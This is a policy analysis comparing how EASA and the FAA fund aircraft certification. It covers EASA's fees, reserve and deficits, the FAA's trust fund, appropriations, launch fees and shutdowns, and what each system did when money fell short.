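For work outside the EU, applicants pay travel expenses on top of the fee. EASA adds up the cost of transport, a daily allowance for hotels and meals, and the time spent travelling, charged at the hourly rate, then subtracts the average cost of a trip inside the EU. European applicants share the cost of trips inside the EU, so a manufacturer in Finland does not pay more than one close to EASA's offices in Cologne.

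### How much the largest manufacturers pay

A manufacturer continues to pay after its airliner enters service. Take a European company with one certified type of more than 150 tonnes, over 7,000 design staff and over 20,000 production staff, and assume that EASA rather than a national authority oversees its factories. Its fees for one year are:

- €1,621,840 for the type certificate
- €3,996,860 for surveillance of its design organisation
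- €3,900,000 for surveillance of its production organisation.

The total is about €9.5 million, or 5.6 percent of the fee income EASA expects in 2026. More than four fifths of it depends on how many people design and build the company's aircraft, rather than on the number of aircraft types it has.

A real manufacturer of this size would probably have several types. If it held four certificates for aircraft of more than 150 tonnes and one for a smaller airliner, it would pay about €7.5 million a year in certificate fees, after a 25 percent discount on the fourth certificate in the same category. If EASA were also assessing a new large airliner for the company, its total bill would reach €18.2 million, or 10.6 percent of EASA's fee income. Applications for changes and repairs would add to that.

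These are estimates from the tariff. EASA's accounts break down fee income by type of fee, not by payer, so they do not show what Airbus or any other company pays. The tariff does suggest that the largest companies pay a large share of the fees. A design organisation with 5,000 to 7,000 staff pays €1,527,500 a year for surveillance, but one with more than 7,000 pays over two and a half times as much. Few companies employ that many aircraft designers, so the highest band may apply to only one or two. The fee for that band equals about 40 percent of what all design organisations paid for surveillance in 2024, although the two figures come from different tariffs.

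A manufacturer that paid about a tenth of EASA's budget would be important to the agency's finances, but it couldn't stop paying for surveillance without giving up its approvals to design and build aircraft. It could more realistically lobby over the next tariff, and that would affect EASA's income as a whole, not the outcome of one project.

### Fee income and hiring

EASA cannot hire more engineers just because its fee income grows. The EU budget sets the number of posts it may have, which rose only 2 percent, from 685 in 2025 to 700 in 2026. EASA gains 16 posts in the two lowest grades for administrators, the category that covers most professional staff, and loses one assistant post. It also expects to have 106 contract staff and 24 experts on secondment from national authorities, the same as in 2025.

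The ceiling limits how far EASA could pursue fees in order to grow, because its managers could not use the extra money to enlarge the permanent staff without EU approval. If applications rise quickly, EASA may receive the money to handle them before it gets the posts.

EASA outsources certification and oversight tasks to national aviation authorities and to accredited organisations known as qualified entities. The national authorities recover their costs for these tasks from EASA and may not charge the companies under review, so the companies do not pay twice. In 2024 EASA spent €22.6 million on this outsourcing, 15 percent more than in 2023. It attributed the increase to an unexpectedly high number of applications, extra oversight work and limited internal resources.

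The outsourcing budget for 2026 is about €26 million, which EASA divides among some 3,500 contracts. In June the Management Board added up to €3.5 million from the fee reserve because airfares had risen and more companies than expected had applied for approvals in areas such as flight simulators (EASA, *Management Board Decision 07-2026*, 2026). The reserve let EASA respond within the year, without waiting for new posts or a new tariff. But outsourcing can't fully replace permanent staff. EASA still needs its own experts to plan the work and judge the results, and national authorities have their own duties and may be short of engineers at the same time.

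### Objections to the 2026 rates

The new tariff grew out of a study group that EASA's Management Board set up to examine the agency's finances. According to *EASA feedback on Fees and Charges 2026*, a May 2025 notice by the European Regions Airline Association, the group made two main recommendations. The first was to change the fees so that they cover all costs, which Flottau's *EASA Proposes Higher Fees Starting In 2026* described as a "significant hike" in existing fees. The second was to fund regulatory work on air traffic management through a charge on flights, paid by airlines and other users of European airspace.

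The Management Board wanted the reform to succeed. In *CAAR 2024*, EASA's annual activity report, the board's chair called the adoption of the new fees a critical step for 2025. The board later gave the Commission a favourable opinion on the draft, but it had helped to start the plan, so its opinion is weak evidence that the rates are fair.

Business aviation objected most strongly to new fees for foreign operators that fly into the EU. In *EBAA Responds to EASA's TCO Fee Proposal*, Agko (2025) argued on behalf of the European Business Aviation Association that the fees would burden small companies most. Many of the association's British members have counted as foreign operators since Brexit. An operator of light aircraft would pay €750 to €3,000 for authorisation and €1,500 to €6,000 a year for monitoring, depending on fleet size. Agko compared these fees with Britain's charge of £96 for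 a similar approval.

The association also feared retaliation. According to Agko, the United States waives such fees for European operators as long as Europe does the same, so European companies could pay more abroad. The International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, and the business aviation group signed a joint letter to Europe's national aviation authorities. Agko reported that EASA replied that the financial impact would be minor.

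EASA is probably right about most individual operators. An operator with up to five light aircraft pays €750 once and then €1,500 a year, which is little compared with the cost of running a business jet. At EASA's hourly rate, that covers about two hours of work on the authorisation and four hours of monitoring a year. Agko is right that small fleets pay more per aircraft, since a company with one aircraft pays €1,500 a year for it and a company with 60 pays €100 for each. But checking an operator's safety record and procedures takes some time however few aircraft it has. The risk of retaliation is harder to dismiss, because it depends on decisions in other countries and could cost European operators more than EASA collects.

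The objections did not change these rates. The November regulation set the same fees for light operators that Agko had listed in September, and operators of heavy aircraft pay twice as much for authorisation and monitoring. EASA had little money at stake, since foreign operators paid only €331,000 in 2024 under the old rules, or about 0.3 percent of fee income.

Agko also complained that EASA had not explained the costs behind the fees. EASA responded to the consultation in writing, but ERA shares its copy of the response and its own summary only with members. The regulation partly addresses the complaint through the yearly cost breakdown for the Stakeholder Advisory Body. It does not require EASA to publish that breakdown, so passengers and independent researchers may still be unable to check whether a fee matches the work.

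The association also objected that operators should not pay for EASA's growing work on subjects such as sustainability, which it thinks the EU should fund. The separate accounts prevent this in principle, but the decision to let the fee reserve cover subsidy shortfalls until 2027 gives the objection some force. The proposed charge on airspace users, which the November regulation does not include, would go further by moving part of the cost of regulatory work from taxpayers to airlines.

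## How Congress pays for the FAA's certification work

Air travellers pay for most of the FAA's work, including certification, through taxes that have nothing to do with any manufacturer's application.

### From the ticket tax to the certification budget

Airlines add a federal tax of 7.5 percent to domestic fares. This money goes to the Airport and Airway Trust Fund, along with charges on flight segments and taxes on air cargo and aviation fuel, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Transportation FY2027 Funding Request* (2026). Congress last renewed these taxes in 2024, through fiscal year 2028.

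The FAA's fiscal year begins in October, but Congress often approves its budget much later. For 2026, Congress combined the FAA's budget with those of defence, health, labour and other departments in one package, AIN (2026) reported. The House gave its final approval on 3 February, four months into the fiscal year, by 217 votes to 214, according to AAAE's *House Passes FY26 Funding Bills for DOT/FAA and Other Departments* (2026). The package funded the Department of Homeland Security only until 13 February, which suggests that the hardest dispute holding up the certification budget had little to do with aircraft.

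The package included $13.71 billion for FAA operations. The FAA expects the trust fund to cover about 95 percent of its operations spending in 2026 and the general fund to cover the rest, down from 9 percent in 2025. Because Congress sets the total, a drop in ticket sales does not automatically cut the certification budget the way a drop in fees could at EASA. Congress can cover the shortfall with the trust fund's balance or general revenue.

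The FAA's $1.80 billion safety oversight and certification organisation employs the equivalent of 7,482 full-time staff. Within it, the Aircraft Certification Service sets design standards, issues approvals, and oversees manufacturers and people with delegated authority.

The Aircraft Certification Service received $379.2 million for 2026, according to a March letter to Congress from the Aerospace Industries Association (2026), which represents manufacturers. This figure is best treated as approximate, because the letter is not entirely reliable on budgets. For example, it gives the 2026 budget of the FAA's commercial space office as $41.7 million, while the FAA's own figure is $39.6 million.

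The Aircraft Certification Service receives about a fifth of the safety organisation's budget and 1.7 percent of the FAA's regular budget of $22.58 billion. A passenger who buys a $300 domestic ticket pays $22.50 in ticket tax. If the FAA divided that money in the same proportions as its budget, about 38 cents would go to the service.

Even so, $379.2 million is more than EASA's entire 2026 budget of €259.1 million at any recent exchange rate. A regulator can therefore have a large certification budget while charging domestic manufacturers almost nothing, although the FAA is not necessarily better funded than EASA, because the two figures cover different work.

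The table uses the FAA's figures. The fee line combines foreign certification with foreign repair stations, which are maintenance companies outside the United States.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA operations | $13.48 billion | $13.71 billion | $14.19 billion |
| Safety oversight and certification | $1.83 billion | $1.80 billion | $1.84 billion |
| Full-time equivalents in safety oversight and certification | 7,711 | 7,482 | 7,605 |
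| Fees for foreign repair stations and certification | $11.3 million | $11.6 million (estimate) | $12.7 million (estimate) |

The table shows $32 million and 229 full-time equivalents less for the safety organisation in 2026 than in 2025. Some or all of this apparent cut may be staff who moved to another office when the FAA reorganised in 2026. The reorganisation created separate offices for safety management and for advanced aviation technologies, which together have 221 full-time equivalents and do not appear in the 2025 figures. The table therefore cannot show whether Congress reduced the resources for certification.

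### Moving money during the year

Salaries and related expenses take up 84 percent of the safety organisation's budget, so if the workload grows, the FAA needs more people, and it usually has to ask Congress for them well in advance. In April 2026, it published its request for fiscal year 2027, which starts that October.

The FAA has limited freedom to move money. Under rules that have hardly changed since 2004, it must go through a formal process with the appropriations committees to shift more than $5 million between programmes. The FAA complains that inflation has eroded this threshold. For 2027 it asked Congress to raise the limit to $30 million or 10 percent of a programme's funding, whichever is less. It also asked for the power, which it has never had, to transfer up to 10 percent of an appropriation to another account.

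EASA can respond to a surge in applications more easily than the FAA because it can draw on its reserve of unspent fees. But the FAA's restrictions on moving money also protect certification. Without them, managers could take money from certification when air traffic control was short of staff.

Congress also attaches conditions to the money. The FAA's proposed text for 2027 would require a yearly report on how the agency plans to hire, train and retain certification staff, including hiring targets and how many employees it expects to lose. Legislators could use the report to spot a shortage of engineers before it delayed approvals, or to press for faster approvals.

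### The fees the FAA may charge

The main rules on certification fees are in section 45305 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code. It requires the FAA to collect fees for 11 services, including registering an aircraft, recording a lender's claim on one, and issuing a certificate to a pilot or other airman. No fee may exceed the estimated cost of the service. The list does not include type or production certificates.

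The same section allows the FAA to charge foreign governments and companies for certification, wherever it does the work, as long as the fees are consistent with aviation safety agreements. The FAA could therefore charge Airbus for validating a European design, but the section does not authorize it to charge Boeing for certifying an American one. EASA charges both domestic and foreign manufacturers.

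An older provision, section 45301, requires fees for some services that the FAA provides abroad, but since 2000 it has exempted production certification work for products made outside the United States. Section 45305, which dates from 2012, applies despite the general fee rules in section 45301, so the FAA can apparently charge foreign companies even for the exempted work.

For aircraft that do not provide air transportation, U.S. Code section 45302 caps the fee for a pilot's certificate at just $12 and the fee for registering an aircraft after a sale at $25, before adjustment for inflation. These caps apply only where the FAA has not introduced a fee for the same service under section 45305.

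Congress keeps control of the money even when it has authorised a fee. Under section 45305, the FAA may not collect a fee unless an appropriations act has already provided for spending it on the service it covers. The FAA's proposed text for 2027 would let it add income from issuing, renewing or modifying certificates to its operations budget. A legislature could use the same arrangement for a much larger fee, and would then decide both whether firms pay and whether the regulator may spend the money.

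The FAA expects to collect $11.6 million from foreign repair stations and foreign certification in 2026, or 0.6 percent of its safety organisation's budget. EASA collected more than twice as much in 2024 from maintenance companies outside the EU alone. If every foreign company stopped paying the FAA, the loss would be too small to put much pressure on its certification decisions.

American applicants can still pay for individual findings. The FAA authorises private engineers to approve certain technical data, and a small manufacturer without its own ODA may hire one of them. The manufacturer then pays the person who makes the finding, which is a closer financial tie than EASA's fees create. Section 45304 lets the FAA set a maximum price for such services. A cap protects the applicant from overcharging but does not reduce the engineer's interest in being hired again. It also has little effect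 on ODA staff, who receive a salary from the manufacturer.

For years Congress also used appropriations acts to stop the FAA from creating new aviation user fees by regulation without specific authority in law. The FAA's proposed text for 2027 contains no such ban, but Congress writes the final act and can include one. Dropping the ban would not give the FAA the authority missing from section 45305, so the FAA would almost certainly need a new law to charge fees comparable to Europe's for American type certificates.

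### Why earlier fee proposals failed

The best-known fights over aviation fees in Washington were about air traffic control. In 2007 the Bush administration proposed replacing the ticket tax with charges based on the cost of handling each airline's flights. Operators of private and business aircraft would have kept paying fuel taxes, but at much higher rates.

The large airlines supported the change, arguing that their passengers were subsidising business jets, which use the same controllers and radar but pay much less towards them. Groups representing private pilots, business jet operators and makers of light aircraft opposed it because their members would have paid more. They also preferred fuel taxes, which are simple to collect and which only Congress can raise, to charges that the FAA might adjust. Congress did not adopt the plan.

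The Obama administration's first budget, in 2009, included a plan to replace some aviation taxes with direct charges starting in 2011. The same groups objected, and the administration dropped the plan from its next budget. It later proposed a charge of $100 per flight for many aircraft that use air traffic control, but Congress did not adopt it.

These defeats are weak evidence of how Congress would react to a fee for type certificates, because none of the main proposals was for such a fee. Congress authorised some smaller fees when it added section 45305 in 2012, but it left out American type certificates. A certification fee would fall on a few manufacturers instead of thousands of aircraft owners, and it would raise far less money. Even if it covered the whole budget of the Aircraft Certification Service, it would replace less than 3 percent of the FAA's operations funding.

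The same groups still defend the current system. The 2026 appropriations package bans using its money to "plan, design or implement" the privatisation of air traffic control or its separation from the FAA. NBAA, the business aviation association, had campaigned for that wording and said the ban would keep air traffic control under congressional oversight. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) also welcomed a ban in an earlier Senate bill. AOPA's *Senate ATC modernization funding bill blocks privatization* pointed out that users of the aviation system already provide most of the FAA's money through taxes.

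That argument is weaker for certification, because the manufacturer receives the certificate and earns money from selling the aircraft. With a fee, the price of each aircraft could reflect the cost of certifying it, whereas now everyone who buys a ticket bears that cost, whatever aircraft they fly on.

### Launch fees for rocket companies

Congress has been more willing to charge rocket companies. Its 2025 budget law introduced a fee for every launch or reentry under an FAA licence or permit, starting in 2026. The company pays a rate per pound of payload, up to a fixed maximum, under the U.S. Code's *Space launch and reentry licensing and permitting user fees*. Flying reported that the 2026 rate is 25 cents a pound, with a maximum of $30,000, and that the fees will rise in later years.

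Suppose that a rocket carries a payload of 40,000 pounds. The fee is

40,000 × $0.25 = $10,000.

The maximum fee applies only to payloads above 120,000 pounds. The FAA forecasts 225 launches and reentries in the 2026 fiscal year. If each carried 40,000 pounds, the fees would bring in $2.25 million, or 6 percent of the $39.6 million that Congress gave the FAA's space office. Even if companies paid the maximum for every launch and reentry, the total would be $6.75 million, or 17 percent.

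According to the FAA's *Space Launch and Reentry Licensing and Permitting User Fees* (2026), companies pay only after the vehicle has flown, not when they apply for a licence, and they owe nothing for a launch called off before lift-off. If the FAA refuses a licence, it therefore gives up any fees from the launches that would have followed. This conflict of interest is weak at $10,000 a launch, but it would be much more serious if Congress raised the fee enough to fund most of the office.

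The fee also depends little on how much work the FAA does. A new type of rocket with a light payload may take months to assess, while a familiar one with a heavy payload may need little extra checking, yet the fee is higher for the second. Congress wrote the amounts into the law, so neither the FAA nor the companies can negotiate them, and the FAA does not plan to write a regulation. A company that does not pay within 30 days owes interest and charges, and it can eventually lose its licence.

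Under the U.S. Code, the FAA can spend 70 percent of the money without another vote in Congress and without a deadline. This gives the space office a small source of income that does not depend on an annual appropriation, somewhat like EASA's fees. The Aircraft Certification Service has no comparable fund for its domestic work.

The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* reported that some former FAA officials had argued for charging commercial space licence holders. It noted that fees could help with perceived budget shortfalls or reduce the cost to taxpayers of activities that companies mostly carry out for profit. Airliner manufacturing is also mostly done for profit. The two industries may be treated differently because passengers' taxes already pay for aircraft certification, while no ticket tax funds the regulation of rocket companies.

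The FAA's space office still needs an appropriation despite the launch fee. For 2027 the FAA asked Congress for $56.8 million for the office, 43 percent more than in 2026. It cited a licensing backlog, but in the same document it said it expected to keep meeting the legal time limits for reviewing applications, 180 days for a licence and 120 days for a permit. Both statements can be true if companies wait a long time before the formal review begins. Otherwise the backlog may be less serious than the request implies.

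### Industry pressure through the budget

Aircraft manufacturers lobby Congress over the FAA's certification budget, though they do not pay for it. In a March 2026 letter, the Aerospace Industries Association asked House appropriators to give the Aircraft Certification Service at least $379.2 million again in 2027. It wanted the money to help recruit and train engineers, inspectors and human factors specialists, and to make certification more efficient. It also asked for at least $1.8 billion for the wider safety organisation, including its inspectors.

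The association addressed the letter to the four senior members of the committee and subcommittee that write the FAA's budget. One of them, James Clyburn, represents part of South Carolina, where Boeing assembles the 787. Stigler would expect an industry to exert influence through this kind of connection. The letter does not show such influence, because the association did not use it to ask for easier certification findings or for help with a particular aircraft.

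Manufacturers have good reason to want a well-staffed FAA, because a shortage of engineers can delay a new airliner, and the delay can cost far more than the engineers' salaries. Congress appropriates the money for those salaries, so manufacturers can ask for more staff at almost no cost to themselves and may lobby for a larger certification budget. European manufacturers have to weigh faster service against higher fees, which gives them a reason to resist a larger budget.

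That helps with underfunding, but it may influence how the FAA uses the money. Companies gain more from staff who process applications than from staff who look for violations in factories. The FAA's request for 2027 contains money for both:

- $9.1 million and 46 posts to "Expedite Certification Services"
- $5.3 million and 45 posts for more oversight of manufacturers and operators.

Despite its name, the larger item would do little to speed up airliner approvals. The 46 posts are for inspectors who handle drone permits, certificates and surveillance. Another $4.0 million would pay contractors, mainly to build an online application system. The FAA cited a presidential order on drones and several requirements in the 2024 aviation law, so the pressure to move faster came from the president and Congress as well as companies. Hiring more inspectors is a safer way to shorten a queue than doing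 fewer checks.

The smaller item is more relevant to aircraft certification. It includes 24 posts for the Aircraft Certification Service, which the FAA said it needed because of a "growing backlog of aircraft certifications" and because it wanted more inspectors at Boeing and other manufacturers. Elsewhere in the request, the FAA linked the backlog to a rising number of certifications of operators and airmen, and it did not say in either passage how many applications were waiting. The request shows that the FAA thought it needed more staff, but it is weak evidence that airliner approvals were running late.

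The 24 posts would cost about $2.5 million in 2027, less than EASA charges for one year's assessment of a single large airliner. That figure counts the posts as 12 full-time equivalents, presumably because the new staff would join during the year, and uses the request's average cost of about $208,000 per full-time equivalent.

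## What happened when the money fell short

The effects of a funding system are easiest to see when money suddenly runs short. EASA has had three such shortfalls since 2005, and the FAA has gone through several government shutdowns. Each is a rough natural experiment, because nobody planned the change in funding as a test. The useful questions in each case are what work stopped, for how long, and who bore the losses.

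### EASA's first deficit

EASA was about two years into its certification work when a €13.5 million deficit led to a crisis meeting of its management board in December 2005. Martin Robinson, who represented private and light aviation on EASA's advisory body, described three options to FlightGlobal:

- raise the hourly rate from €99 to €140, an increase of over 40 percent, to bring in another €15.5 million in 2006
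- stop recruiting and take on less certification work, although EASA was already short of staff
- ask the European Commission for much more public money.

Robinson said the deficit arose largely because EASA had done less certification work than it expected and so collected less in fees. But he also called its finances a "black hole", because the fee system was so complex that it was hard to tell where the losses came from. EASA said only that the board was reviewing the budget because of proposed new duties and the costs of EU enlargement. A new agency has little experience to base a forecast on, so the episode is weak evidence about fees at an established regulator.

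Early in 2006, EASA proposed to quadruple the annual fee for type certificates of aircraft over 50 tonnes, to €480,000, and to raise the hourly rate by 40 percent. Manufacturers in Europe and the United States protested, according to FlightGlobal's *Aircraft makers condemn four-fold increase in charges*. In April, FlightGlobal reported, the Commission proposed a compromise in which the EU would provide stopgap funding against a forecast shortfall of €15 million and the hourly rate would not rise. The fourfold increase in the annual fee went ahead that spring, according to AIN's *Teething EASA confronts budget woes* (2006).

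Taxpayers and the holders of existing certificates therefore shared the cost in 2006, while applicants who paid by the hour were spared. Certificate holders were the easier group to charge, because a company can't easily give up the certificate for an aircraft that airlines are still flying. By November 2006 the industry was instead lobbying to change the law that made it pay for certification.

The lobbying did not succeed. *Commission Regulation (EC) No 593/2007* (2007) required fees to cover all the costs of certification, including continuing oversight. It set the hourly fee at €225, more than twice the 2005 rate, and allowed the European Commission to revise the rates every year. It also required EASA to spend any surplus from fees on certification, which let the agency build a reserve.

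The same regulation let an applicant, with the consent of EASA's executive director, pay the additional cost of having extra staff assigned to its project so that EASA finished sooner than normal. Paying for more engineers is safer than skipping checks, but it favours companies that can afford it. The current regulation still lets EASA charge for extra staff but no longer mentions finishing faster.

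About 18 months passed between the crisis meeting and the new regulation. Neither FlightGlobal nor AIN reported that EASA stopped certifying aircraft in that time. The deficit threatened EASA's hiring more than the work the agency had already started.

### Fee income in the pandemic

During the COVID-19 pandemic, European air traffic in April and May 2020 was 90 percent lower than a year earlier, according to EASA's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report (CAAR) 2020* (2021). EASA had planned to collect €125 million in fees that year, then cut its forecast to €90 million. It collected about €107 million, 15 percent less than originally planned but only 3 percent less than in 2019.

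The comparison with the plan measures the damage better, because a new tariff had raised EASA's rates in January 2020 and partly hid the loss of work. Even so, a 15 percent loss is small compared with the collapse in flying, because companies still owed their annual fees while aircraft were grounded.

EASA's amended budget cut planned staff spending by only 2 percent but operational spending by 37 percent, from €47.1 million to €29.6 million. The agency spent less on outsourcing, travel and expert meetings, and postponed investments in computer systems. Travel restrictions would have prevented some of this work anyway. The national authorities that do outsourced work for EASA probably bore part of the cost.

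These cuts turned out to be larger than necessary. EASA ended the year with a surplus of €9.4 million on its fee-funded work, and its reserve grew from €51.5 million to €60.9 million. A regulator that cannot predict its fee income may cut too much, and the work it postpones does not get done that year even if the money arrives later.

EASA also became more cautious about recruitment and moved staff between units, according to the *2020 discharge*, the European Parliament's yearly review of the agency's accounts. At the end of 2020, EASA had filled 641 of its 680 permitted posts. Brexit had added to its workload by forcing it to resume overseeing 129 organisations outside the EU, a task it had outsourced to the British authority.

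EASA postponed nine of its objectives for the year. It blamed travel restrictions, social distancing and the limited availability of outside partners, and said it had also postponed some work to relieve pressure on the industry. Lack of money was not the main reason for the delays.

EASA gave some help to the companies that owed fees. It stopped charging interest on late payments for invoices issued between February and June 2020 and sent its annual invoices in August instead of June, according to AviTrader's *EASA offers financial relief to aviation industry companies hit by COVID-19*. The relief applied to all companies on the same terms and only delayed payment, so it could not reward a particular applicant or lead to an easier finding, although a critic could see it as a regulator looking after its customers.

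### The deficit behind the 2026 rates

EASA's next deficit began after air traffic had started to recover. Its *2023 Final Annual Accounts* show net deficits of €5.1 million for 2022 and €6.6 million for 2023. Sanctions after Russia's invasion of Ukraine cost EASA about €5 million a year in fees from Russian and Belarusian customers. EASA also waived about €1 million a year in fees for Ukrainian customers.

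The lost fees were about as large as the deficits, but they were not the only cause. In 2023 EASA's staff costs rose by 10 percent and its fee income by only 6 percent. The sanctions still illustrate a risk that theories of regulatory dependence tend to overlook. Governments, not manufacturers, cut off these payments, for reasons unrelated to certification.

In December 2022, EASA's board also decided to finance digital and data projects from the agency's reserve (EASA, 2022). These projects may save money later, but they leave less in the reserve to cover a shortfall.

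According to EASA's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report (CAAR) 2024* (2025), the chair of the board wrote in early 2025 that the agency had taken steps towards financial sustainability but "we are not there yet". The chair also called for EASA to be more selective as resources became scarcer. Yet EASA had hired 49 people in 2024 and ended that year with 97.5 percent of its posts filled, so the deficit had not led to a hiring stop like the one the board considered in 2005.

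The reserve gave EASA time to change its rates. In December 2024 the agency proposed a new tariff to deal with what Agko called its "growing financial deficit", and it planned to draw on the reserve in 2025 while the proposal went through. Past fee payers covered the gap through the reserve. The higher rates for current fee payers took effect in January 2026, four years after the first deficit year began.

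EASA's reserve is now smaller relative to its fee income. At the end of 2020 it equalled almost seven months of fees, while the reserve budgeted for 2026 equals about two and a half months of that year's expected fees. A fall in income like that of 2020 would still be manageable, but if EASA lost half its fees, the reserve would run out in about five months unless the agency cut spending.

### Deferring applications and drawing on the reserve

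A fee-funded authority can also run short of staff because it has too many applications. Since January 2026, the European Commission's fee regulation has allowed EASA to delay starting work on a new application, but only when it faces both an exceptional, temporary increase in workload and a fall in capacity. The rule therefore does not cover a permanent shortage of engineers.

To decide which applications must wait, EASA considers in particular:

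- the resources it has available
- how much work the application needs and for how long
- the effect on its other work
- how relevant the application is to safety.

EASA must apply a fair and transparent procedure, give the applicant its reasons and, where possible, estimate when work will start. It could use the rule to handle a safety modification before a new cabin layout. The list of factors does not include the size of the fee, although the words "in particular" allow for others.

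EASA invoices a deferred application only when work starts. Deferring an application for an airliner of more than 150 tonnes from October to February would push an invoice of almost €2.9 million into the next financial year, so EASA's managers have a financial reason to start large projects first and defer small ones. But deferral costs EASA money, so it has little reason to build up a queue on purpose. The regulation does not require EASA to publish how many applications it has deferred, so outsiders may find it hard to tell how it uses the rule.

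Deferral makes applicants wait, but EASA can also pay for more capacity. In June 2026 it moved up to €3.5 million from its fee reserve to outsourced work, which adds 13 percent to the outsourcing budget and could use almost a tenth of the reserve. According to the decision (EASA, 2026), the original budget was hard to get right because national authorities and other contractors charge for time and materials, so EASA learns the final cost only at the end of the year. EASA had tried multi-year commitments and small initial budgets with later increases, but found that they did not work or took too much administration.

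### Shutdowns at the FAA

A US government shutdown begins when Congress has not approved an agency's funding by the deadline. The FAA may then continue only the work that protects life and property or that the law otherwise requires, and it puts many other employees on unpaid leave, known as furlough.

The 35-day government shutdown of 2018–19 halted work on new aircraft certification, according to a letter from 34 trade associations and unions reported in Fortune's *Government Shutdown Has 'Inflicted Real Damage' to U.S. Aviation System* (2019). Almost three weeks in, the FAA had only just begun to recall a handful of its 3,000 safety inspectors.

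The shortfall affected airlines as well as manufacturers. Delta needed FAA inspectors to approve adding new Airbus A220s to its fleet, and NetJets, which operates business jets, could not add aircraft, according to union officials. Southwest expected to start its flights to Hawaii later than planned. Airbus, however, reported no significant slowdown in deliveries. Manufacturers often had employees authorized to give some of the FAA's approvals, so they could keep working when the inspectors could not.

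The shutdown that began on 1 October 2025 lasted 43 days. Under the government's initial plan, the FAA furloughed 11,322 of its 44,829 employees, about a quarter, according to Wiles in *How the government shutdown is affecting the FAA*. Air traffic controllers stayed at work without pay, but certification was much less protected.

The fullest account of what happened to certification is the *Testimony of James A. Viola* (2025), given to a Senate subcommittee a few days after the shutdown ended. Viola, who once worked at the FAA, heads the General Aviation Manufacturers Association, which represents makers of business jets, helicopters and light aircraft. He said the agency had kept doing safety inspections and issuing airworthiness directives but could not accept new applications for design or production approvals.

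In a shutdown, therefore, the law protects continuing airworthiness and lets new applications wait, which is the reverse of what application fees pay for.

Projects already under way mostly continued, which Viola credited largely to delegation. But the agency could not fully appoint new people to delegated roles or oversee the people already in them. It used video and local staff to witness some tests because its experts could not travel. As the weeks passed, it recalled some employees for oversight and certification.

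Viola presented this as good management in difficult conditions, and it probably was. But the shortage of public money also shifted work towards people on the manufacturers' payroll just as the FAA had fewer staff to check them. Viola gave no example of a bad finding made during those weeks, but the shift suggests that funding a regulator through the legislature does not always make it less dependent on industry. Companies without delegated authority, which are often small, probably waited longer than those with it.

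Some of the effects lasted longer than the shutdown:

- Viola expected a backlog of flight tests to delay certification for several months, because few FAA pilots have the necessary skills.
- The FAA's safety organisation had been hiring about 600 engineers, pilots, inspectors and other specialists, equal to about 8 percent of its 2026 workforce. Viola feared that some would take other jobs.
- Work stopped on new rules, including an update of the certification standards for airliners.

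A new certification engineer needs 6 to 12 months of training before becoming productive, according to Viola, so losing recruits could slow approvals well into the following year. Viola called the result a "multi-year set back". That estimate deserves some caution because the association was asking Congress for faster hiring and protection from future shutdowns, and Viola did not say how many applications were waiting or how many recruits had withdrawn. The claim that new applications were halted is much more reliable, because the association's own members would have known at once if it were false.

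Some delays also affected pilots and aircraft owners. FAA field offices worked with minimum staff, and there were reports of slow aircraft registrations, according to Flying's *Shutdown Over, But General Aviation Faces Lingering Headaches*. Practical tests for pilots continued because the examiners are independent contractors. As with aircraft certification, work that people outside the FAA could do was disrupted least.

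### Why the trust fund did not keep the FAA open

Passengers kept paying the ticket tax during the 2025 shutdown because it had not lapsed. The FAA could not fully provide the service they were paying for, because it could not spend the money in the trust fund without an appropriation.

The U.S. House of Representatives' proposed *Aviation Funding Stability Act of 2025* (2025) would remove this obstacle by letting the FAA use trust fund money that Congress had not already committed whenever the agency's appropriation lapsed. EASA's own board can already release money from its fee reserve, while the FAA could not decide on its own to use the trust fund.

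Members of Congress have introduced versions of this bill since 2019, but none has passed, Fortune (2025) reported. The House version from September 2025 would fund FAA programmes for up to 30 days, according to AOPA's *Bill introduced to shield FAA from government shutdowns*. Both long shutdowns lasted longer than that.

In November 2025, House members introduced another bill, the Aviation Funding Solvency Act. During a shutdown, it would let the FAA draw on a government fund that insures airlines against war risks and holds more than $2.6 billion, according to AAAE's *House Committee Clears Bill to Protect Aviation During Government Shutdown* (2025). The FAA's normal funding would repay the insurance fund once the shutdown ended. At the 2026 rate of spending, $2.6 billion would cover all FAA operations for about ten weeks.

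Certification might still be underfunded. If the money could not cover everything, the FAA would have to pay air traffic controllers first, according to the American Action Forum's *Lawmakers Introduce Legislation to Fund FAA Activities During Future Shutdowns*. That order makes sense, because a lack of controllers disrupts flights at once, while a delayed type certificate harms few people in the first weeks.

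The House transportation committee approved the bill in December 2025, but Avi-Go's *US Congress Passes Temporary Funding Bill* listed it as still under consideration in September 2026. Another partial shutdown began on 31 January 2026 and lasted four days, two of them on a weekend, according to NATA's *Congress Ends Partial Government Shutdown* (2026). A stopgap now funds the FAA until 11 December 2026, according to AAAE's *House Passes Continuing Resolution to Fund Federal Government Until December 11* (2026). Another shutdown could begin if Congress does not act by then.

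Congress has been more willing to fix individual problems. A shutdown in 2013 closed the office that registers aircraft and held up almost $2 billion in transactions, according to Viola. Congress declared that office essential in 2018, and it stayed open during the 2025 shutdown. Lawmakers could do the same for new certification projects, which would be a smaller change than protecting the whole FAA.

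### How far the two agencies can be compared

EASA and the FAA faced different funding shocks. In 2020 EASA collected about 15 percent less in fees than planned, but it could still spend what it collected and kept working. In 2025 the FAA had to stop accepting new projects for 43 days, though Congress later funded it for the full year.

These cases therefore cannot show how EASA would cope if it had to stop spending overnight, or how the FAA would cope with a certification budget 15 percent smaller for a year. They are also weak evidence about safety, because nobody has counted the design faults that either authority missed for lack of money, and such faults might appear only years later.

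Disputes unrelated to aviation can stop certification work at the FAA, even when the industry is healthy and the trust fund has money. EASA's fees protect it from most such disputes but leave it exposed to downturns, sanctions and its own forecasting errors. So far, its reserve and help from the EU have kept those problems from stopping its work.

### Queues in ordinary years

A regulator can also be short of money every year without ever having a crisis. The best evidence of this would be an independent audit that counted applications and measured how long each one waited, but routine financial audits don't measure waiting times. According to the European Parliament, the European Court of Auditors found that EASA's 2020 accounts were reliable and its transactions legal, but an agency could get that result however long its applicants waited.

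EASA says that in 2020 it received more than 2,500 applications for initial certification and related approvals and issued more than 2,000 certificates. The difference of about 500 is not the size of its backlog, because some projects take years and applicants may abandon others. But EASA also said it used some of its time that year to finish backlogged projects, so it had a backlog before the pandemic.

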